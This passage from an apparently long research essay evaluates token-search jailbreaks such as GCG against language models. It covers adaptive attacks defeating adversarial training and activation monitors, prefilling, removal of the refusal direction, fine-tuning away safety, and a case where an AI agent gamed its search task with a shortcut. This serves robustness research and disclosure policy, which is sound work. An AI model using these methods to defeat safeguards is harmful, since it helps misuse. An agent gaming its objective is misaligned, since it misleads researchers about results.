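Adversarial training adds attacks to the training data, along with the responses the model should have given. Nasr and colleagues tested three models with training of this kind, including Meta-SecAlign. A fixed attack on Meta-SecAlign succeeded 2% of the time, and an adaptive one 96%. Their explanation is that the models had learned from attacks computed in advance, and that this doesn't generalize to new ones. Research on images had led to the same conclusion years earlier. There, the method that worked was to run a new attack against the current model at every step of training:

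minimize over θ the average of [ maximum over s of loss(θ, q, s) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, q is a request, s is the attack, and the loss is high when the model complies. The inner maximization is a search for attacks, and the outer minimization is ordinary training. Training this way makes the model robust only to the kind of attack used in the inner search.

Running a new attack search for each training example takes a language model developer a lot of computing time. In the Faster-GCG tests, one GCG search on Llama-2 took 49 minutes, so searches for 1,000 examples would take more than 800 hours if run one after another. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to train against faster, weaker attacks, and the resulting model may resist only those.

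Boreiko and colleagues' results show signs of this. Between Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, GCG's success rate fell from 36% to 10%, while the random search's rose from 82% to 97%. They suspect that Meta trained the newer model against gibberish, because the successful strings they found for it used more common token pairs. If so, the training made GCG, the best-known attack, less effective without making the model harder to jailbreak.

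### Training and monitoring internal activations

Since suffixes work partly by weakening the refusal signal inside the model, a defence could act on the model's activations instead of the text. Circuit Breakers, one such defence, trains the model to divert the activations that lead to harmful output. An adaptive attack by Nasr and colleagues succeeded against it every time.

Other defences leave the model unchanged and monitor its activations for signs of an attack. JBShield flags an input when the signals for harmful content and for a jailbreak are both strong. Its developers reported a 0% attack success rate on Llama-3-8B, and their tests included attacks they had adapted to the defence.

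Derya and Sunar's first adapted search got harmful answers past the detector for only 6 of 100 requests. Their second succeeded on 47 at its best setting, and their third also succeeded on 47. Leaving out requests for which the search produced no candidate suffix, the success rates of the second and third searches were 50% and 53.4%. A researcher who stopped after the first search could have truthfully written that the defence withstood an adaptive attack.

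They also propose a replacement that tracks the refusal signal across several layers and tokens. Their best attack designed with full knowledge of the new detector succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. Similarly, *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports that its adaptive attacks had an average success rate of 74% against earlier defences, but its own detector caught an average of 85% of attempts under three adaptive versions of GCG.

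Both new detectors may really be better. Derya and Sunar give a plausible reason. The attacker has to suppress the refusal signal while keeping the pattern of signals looking normal, and these aims conflict. But in both cases the people who designed the defence also designed the attacks on it, as was true of JBShield's 0%.

### People against programs

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. People and the automated search both attempted 29 combinations of task, model and defence. For each combination, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded on 69% of them.

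This is strong evidence that the search missed attacks, because people found them, but weaker evidence that a person is a better attacker than a program. Up to several hundred people worked on each case, while the search ran once, with no restarts. Only three people attempted all 29 cases. The best succeeded in 75% of them, about two cases more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The program was also a language model writing readable text, so the result doesn't directly compare people with token search.

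For someone testing a model, whether people and programs find different weaknesses matters much more than which of them finds more, because the lower bound comes from everything that either found. People can invent new approaches, while a program can try thousands of variations on a known one. The random search with a hand-written template combines the two, which may explain why it was so far ahead in Boreiko and colleagues' tests.

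### What a claim of robustness should report

A low success rate is more convincing the harder the researchers tried to raise it. Nasr and colleagues argue that the researcher's job is to try as hard as possible to break the defence and fail. Readers can judge that effort only if the paper describes it.

A description of the test should first state which parts of the input the attacker controls, what access the attacker has, what the attacker knows about the defence, and how many queries, tokens and attempts are allowed. It should then show that the attack is strong enough to succeed on the same model without the defence, or on a problem with a known solution, and that it succeeds more often with a bigger budget. A graph of success against budget is better than a single figure, because a curve that is still rising at the end means the search stopped too soon.

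At least one attack should be adaptive, and the paper should report how many versions of it the researchers tried, since Derya and Sunar's first version would have led to the wrong conclusion. The attacks should also differ in kind, including token searches in more than one position, readable attacks and some human effort. The main result should be the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded, reported with the number of requests, a margin of error and the judge's error rates.

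An attack's success rate should be reported with the defence's effect on ordinary use, because a model that refuses every request also resists every attack. In the tool-use test, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of ordinary tasks with Protect AI or PIGuard in place, compared with 74% without them. A defence that prevents so many ordinary tasks may stop some attacks simply because the agent does less.

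Proofs should be reported separately from measurements. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) does this for a system that limits what untrusted text can make a model do. It proves that such text cannot authorize an action, and separately reports that the model's answers withstood 94% of attacks in a fixed set and a somewhat smaller share of adaptive attacks. In the adaptive tests, all 12 attempts to authorize an action failed. Those 12 failures alone would be compatible with a true success rate as high as 22%, so the assurance that untrusted text cannot authorize an action comes from the proof.

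Finally, other people need to be able to attack the defence. Nasr and colleagues ask researchers to release their code and make their systems easy to query. With a closed model, outsiders may be unable to run a white-box search, or to tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter. Releasing the model's weights removes both obstacles if the developer also releases any filters the robustness claim depends on.

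## The case for token search as a test of open-weight models

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run a token search on it. The argument that developers should do so first, before they release the weights, has four premises:

1. Safety training has to hold against people who are trying to defeat it, so direct requests don't test it.
2. Anyone who downloads the weights can compute gradients, so a tester should assume that attackers have them.
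3. A token search is automatic and repeatable, and doesn't depend on the tester's imagination.
4. Nobody can recall released weights, so the test belongs before release.

Most of this would support any strong attack that uses the weights. Only the premise about automation favours token search in particular.

### Why direct requests are not enough

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), from FAR.AI, a research group that tests AI models, tested the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro with requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request, but three simple attacks succeeded 98–100% of the time in every area tested.

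In November, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) reported a similar result for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*. The model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, and with up to 99.4% when the testers supplied the start of its answer.

One objection is that most people who ask for something harmful are not skilled attackers, and a plain refusal may be enough to stop them. That is a good reason to keep testing direct requests, since a model that fails is clearly unsafe. But passing does not show whether a model is robust or fragile.

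Refusals depend on the setting even without a jailbreak. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks when the institute had it attack simulated computer networks.

### Assuming that the attacker has the gradients

Schwinn and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs's principle in support of white-box testing. This rule from cryptography holds that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. Outsiders can test an open-weight model without the company's filters. This is also the realistic test, because people who run a model on their own machines can switch off any filters around it. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) concludes that open-weight models have to rely mainly on their training for safety.

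However, someone who has a model's weights may lack the hardware to use them. Moonshot describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as being in the 3-trillion-parameter class, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). At 4 bits per parameter, the weights alone would need about 1.5 terabytes of memory, or 19 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes each. Computing gradients takes even more memory, and few criminals have that kind of equipment.

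One well-equipped attacker is enough to find a universal suffix and share it. The developer already has the hardware to run the search, which takes little compute compared with training the model. Gradients may not be essential, since random token swaps did about as well as GCG in two of the studies described earlier.

A more serious problem is that a tester who assumes attackers have the weights has little reason to limit the test to tokens. Those attackers can also use stronger attacks, which change the model's embeddings, its activations or the weights themselves. Attacks on embeddings require white-box access, which everyone has to an open-weight model. Some researchers consider these attacks unrealistic because of that requirement, as Schwinn and colleagues note, but the objection doesn't apply to open-weight models. Derya and Sunar cite an embedding attack that succeeded every time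 on both released models trained with Circuit Breakers.

### Automatic and repeatable

The main advantage of automatic search is that a tester can run it on every version of a model, and it adapts to each. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* used GCG in this way on two Llama models with added components that let them answer before using all 32 layers. Each search ran for 150 steps, with 50 requests from each of two benchmarks.

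| Layers used | Llama-3-8B, HarmBench | Llama-3-8B, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4% | 2% |
| 18 | 12% | 0% |
| 21 | 12% | 12% |
| All 32 | 28% | 28% |

On Llama-2-7B, the success rate on HarmBench changed much less, from 36% with 15 layers to 44% with all 32. The searches also produced a loss for every version, which is somewhat informative even when almost no attack succeeds. The differences are harder to interpret, because the versions with fewer layers were also less capable. The attack may have failed on them for the same reason they did worse on ordinary questions.

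A search is hard to repeat exactly. Schwinn and colleagues point out that results can change with the chat template, how the software splits text into tokens, the numerical precision of the weights and the version of the software library. Some fast implementations of attention also give slightly different results from run to run. People still have to choose the algorithm, the target opening and the budget, and the previous section showed how much those choices can affect the success rate.

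A token search depends on human judgement, but if the testers publish their code and settings, other people can check that judgement by rerunning the search or replacing a weak part of it. It is much harder to repeat what a skilled person did by intuition.

AI agents don't remove the need for judgement either. In one experiment in *Claudini*, agents had to design a search for a 15-token input that would make a model produce ten random tokens. Within eight attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had written a program that started the search from an input already containing the ten tokens. With this shortcut, the program reached a loss of 0.04 on new targets, the lowest of any agent. When the researchers used the same program for prompt injection, it did worse than the best older method. They told the agent to stop using the shortcut and left it out of the main comparison.

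### Testing before release

A company can change a closed model after someone finds a jailbreak, but if it publishes a new version of an open-weight model, the old copies remain in use. One attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro reused a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It succeeded every time without changes, and Struppek and colleagues estimate that using it took about 15 minutes. DeepSeek could have found this weakness before release by trying the known prompt, without any token search.

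The test is useful before release because the developer can still act on what it finds. It can retrain the model, offer it only as a hosted service or make it less capable of causing harm. Moonshot took this last approach when it reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, as AsiaOne reported in October 2026. Such a change could be more durable than a refusal, because prefilling can't give a model knowledge that it lacks. Still, the model kept a lot of its ability. AISI found that it did about as well on three simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic released in June 2026.

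Moonshot released the model in October and its weights in November. A gap like this gives outsiders time to test the hosted model while the developer can still change the weights. But they can't run GCG on it without the gradients, so only the developer or testers with early access to the weights can run a white-box search before the weights are released.

### Cheaper ways to get past the refusals

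The most damaging objection is that people who hold the weights don't need a suffix. Suppose an attacker downloads a model that refuses to give pancake recipes. The chance of getting a recipe by way of the target opening t is

p(t | q, s) × p(recipe | q, s, t)

where q is the request and s is the suffix. GCG searches for an s that raises the first factor. With prefilling, the attacker simply writes t at the start of the answer, which in effect sets the first factor to 1. No search is necessary.

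The prefilling study tested 23 kinds of opening on 50 open-weight models from six providers. General-purpose openings drew harmful answers from all 50, often more than 95% of the time. Reasoning models were vulnerable too, and openings written for a particular model could work better still. The weakness found in Kimi K3.1 Pro is therefore common among open-weight models, although its result is extreme.

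Attackers can also modify the model itself so that it stops refusing. Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction using 256 instructions and no further training. Because removing a direction is a simple linear operation, an attacker can build it into the weights once and then use the model normally. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel, calls the technique "abliteration" and discusses it as a route to terrorist misuse.

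Fine-tuning is another option. In the experiment by Qi and colleagues, training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples was enough to make it answer most harmful requests. *Illusory Safety* (2025), also from FAR.AI, found that fine-tuning could make models from DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google comply with harmful requests. Three of the four models tested were closed, so the problem also affects companies that let customers fine-tune hosted models.

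| Route | What the attacker must control | Work required |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | The start of the answer | Writing a short text |
| Removing the refusal direction | Activations or weights | Comparing activations on 256 instructions |
| Fine-tuning | Weights, or a fine-tuning service | Training on as few as 100 examples |
| GCG | The user's message | About 256,000 evaluations per request |

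The other routes also work for many requests at once, whereas a GCG suffix often works for only one. A single person can remove a model's refusals and share the altered model with people who have no technical skill.

In one case, Llama-2-7B with its standard safety instructions, GCG succeeded more often than removing the refusal direction did. But an attacker who runs the model can also delete those instructions, and removing the refusal direction then works on most requests.

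This objection seems decisive if the test is meant to estimate how much a downloaded model could help a criminal. Testers should then assume that the attacker can get past the refusals, and measure what the model can do without them. OpenAI did something like this before releasing its 2025 open-weight models, when it trained a copy to comply with unsafe requests. Getting past refusals also need not make a model less useful. Struppek and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding while jailbroken.

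### What token search can still find

Token search may still be useful for studying safety training itself. Qi and colleagues' more deeply trained model resisted nearly all prefilled openings, but GCG broke it fairly often. A tester who tried only prefilling would have greatly overestimated the model's robustness.

Ben-Tov and colleagues found a related effect on Gemma2-2B. They supplied a compliant opening and compared requests with GCG suffixes to requests with meaningless filler. Many of the suffixes made the prefilling attack more successful, even though the search had optimized them only to produce the opening. These suffixes must also have raised the second factor in the formula above, the chance of a harmful answer after the opening. Token search can therefore reveal a weakness that prefilling alone does not.

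This mostly benefits research. Schwinn and colleagues make the same distinction when they say that robustness research should aim more at lasting improvements in neural networks than at protecting today's products. They add that nobody has yet made even fairly small open models robust, so researchers can do useful work without the largest ones.

The best practical reason to test open-weight models with token search is that some attackers can download the weights but can't change the copy they want to attack. Suppose a company builds a cooking assistant on an open-weight model and forbids pancake recipes. A user can't fine-tune the company's copy or, if the service is well designed, write the start of its answer. But the user can download the same model, search for a suffix that works on it, and paste that suffix into the company's chat. Limits on the number of messages do little to stop this,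 because the search runs on the user's own copy.

Open-weight filters have the same problem. The searches in *Claudini* that got past one such filter, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, excluded special control tokens, so the strings they found contained only tokens that an ordinary message could include. An attacker can't retrain a company's filter, so the easier routes are of little use for getting past it. Prompt injection is similar, because the attacker controls only the email or web page that the model reads.

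These attacks are harder to carry out against deployed models. The company running the model may have fine-tuned it, added secret instructions or stored the weights at lower precision, and any of these changes could stop the suffix from working. Schwinn and colleagues also point out that real attackers often have to get past several filters and monitoring systems as well as the model.

Token search also isn't always necessary when the attacker controls only the input. The old jailbreak that worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro needed only the user's message. Another of the three attacks used prefilling through DeepSeek's hosted service, which let customers write the start of an answer. It makes sense to try known prompts and prefilling first, then token search on models that withstand them. Meta-SecAlign is a good candidate for token search, since it resisted nearly all of a fixed set of attacks but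 not the searches designed for it.

Token search on open models could also expose weaknesses that closed models share, but the evidence for this is weak. Suffixes sometimes transfer between similar models, but in the most direct test on recent closed models, suffixes found on Qwen almost never transferred. Other methods can also find shared weaknesses, as the jailbreak that worked on two generations of DeepSeek models shows.

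### Whether real attackers use such strings

People who misuse models probably don't use token search very often, because the alternatives are much easier. The evidence for this is indirect, since criminals don't publish their methods. Schwinn and colleagues note that image classifiers that resisted small changes to pixels could still fail when the colours or the weather changed. Developers who train against strange suffixes could likewise improve their results on the test without stopping the attacks that people actually use.

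A test can still be useful without imitating a typical attacker. If a search finds a string that gets a harmful answer, the weakness is real whether or not anyone has used it. The objection is stronger when the search fails, because resistance to GCG is little evidence that a model will resist role-plays or reworded requests, which people are much more likely to try.

Token search may also become more common as it gets easier. *Claudini* had several AI models design attack algorithms, including Kimi K2.6, an earlier open-weight model from Moonshot. Kimi's best method had a loss of 0.24 on new targets, about the same as the 0.26 for Claude Opus 4.6's method. Against the smaller, 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, Kimi's method succeeded 92% of the time and Claude's 84%. An attacker with enough computing power could therefore get expert help from an open-weight model, which its developer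 can't shut off.

### Whether publishing attacks helps misusers

Security researchers often warn a company privately before they publish an attack, as Zou and colleagues did with GCG. This works less well for open-weight models, because a fix doesn't reach the copies people have already downloaded.

FAR.AI's policy is to tell developers about weaknesses they can patch, and to share unpatched or unpatchable ones with the wider community. Companies that build products on the model can add their own filters once they know about a weakness. Struppek and colleagues describe each attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro in a few sentences, and give its success rate and the time it took.

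*Claudini* went further and released all its attack programs. It argues that the weaknesses exist anyway, that secrecy mostly hurts defenders, and that the risk is limited because the attacks need gradients. That limit does little to protect open-weight models, since anyone can compute their gradients.

Their own results also suggest that publishing attack methods helps attackers, since the agents designed much better attacks when they started with the full library of published methods than when they started with GCG alone.

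Publishing token-search algorithms seems right in most cases. People who run a model themselves already have easier ways around its refusals, so a better search adds little to the danger, and defenders need strong attacks to test against. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a rigorous science of the subject requires openness about methods and evaluations as well as weights. Whether to publish is a harder decision for attacks on hosted models and open-weight filters. Attackers have fewer alternatives there, which makes token search most useful as a test but also means a published attack can do more harm.

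Publishing a search program is also less risky than publishing a working string, because running the program takes skill and computing power, while anyone can paste a universal suffix into a chat. Researchers can release the code, settings and success rates while giving the strings only to developers and companies that host the model. They rarely need to publish the model's harmful answers.

### Who runs the test

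Token search is well established in research. Derya and Sunar (2026) call GCG "a standard benchmark for LLM safety", and the study of Llama models with fewer layers used it as the representative token-level attack. *HarmBench* (2024), a public test tool, includes three versions of GCG, along with AutoPrompt, PEZ, GBDA and an older token search called UAT. Anyone can run these on an open-weight model.

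Using these tools doesn't guarantee a good test. Ubicloud, a cloud company, reports a jailbreak score of 93.5 out of 100 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, using PAIR and GCG from JailbreakBench, but FAR.AI's three attacks got past the same model's refusals almost every time. The two tests used different requests and judges, but that can hardly explain such a large difference. Most likely, the benchmark's attacks were too weak. If the test reused old GCG strings instead of running a new search, it measured only whether those strings transfer to DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

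Evidence that developers run token searches before they release weights is harder to find. Microsoft reports some use of GCG in the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024). The company's red team, a group that attacks its products to find weaknesses, spent two weeks testing the open-weight model Phi-4 with jailbreaks, encoded prompts and long conversations. The team also used GCG to find suffixes on an earlier model, phi-3-medium, and found that they did not transfer to Phi-4.

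That is a much weaker test than running GCG directly on Phi-4, which Microsoft could have done because it had the weights, and which anyone could do after the release. Suffixes often fail to transfer even between closely related models, so the result is weak evidence about whether suffixes optimized on Phi-4 would work. The report is also from 2024, so it isn't evidence of what developers usually do in 2026. OpenAI's main test of what attackers could get from its 2025 open-weight models used fine-tuning, which is closer to what someone with the weights would probably do.

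Governments have given a lot of attention to capabilities when evaluating open-weight models. In 2026, the US standards agency NIST published an evaluation of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, that focused on hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, the model reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best US models reached 28.5. The evaluation also found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop working cyberattacks. AISI's tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro also measured how well it could attack networks. This focus on capabilities fits the objection that there are easier ways than token search to get past refusals, because a model's capabilities matter more when its refusals are easy to remove.

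FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) uses another measure, the cost of a reliable jailbreak. It compares four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed by a factor of more than a hundred. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. An open-weight model would score very low on this measure if a few lines of prefilled text were enough to jailbreak it, no matter how long a token search took.
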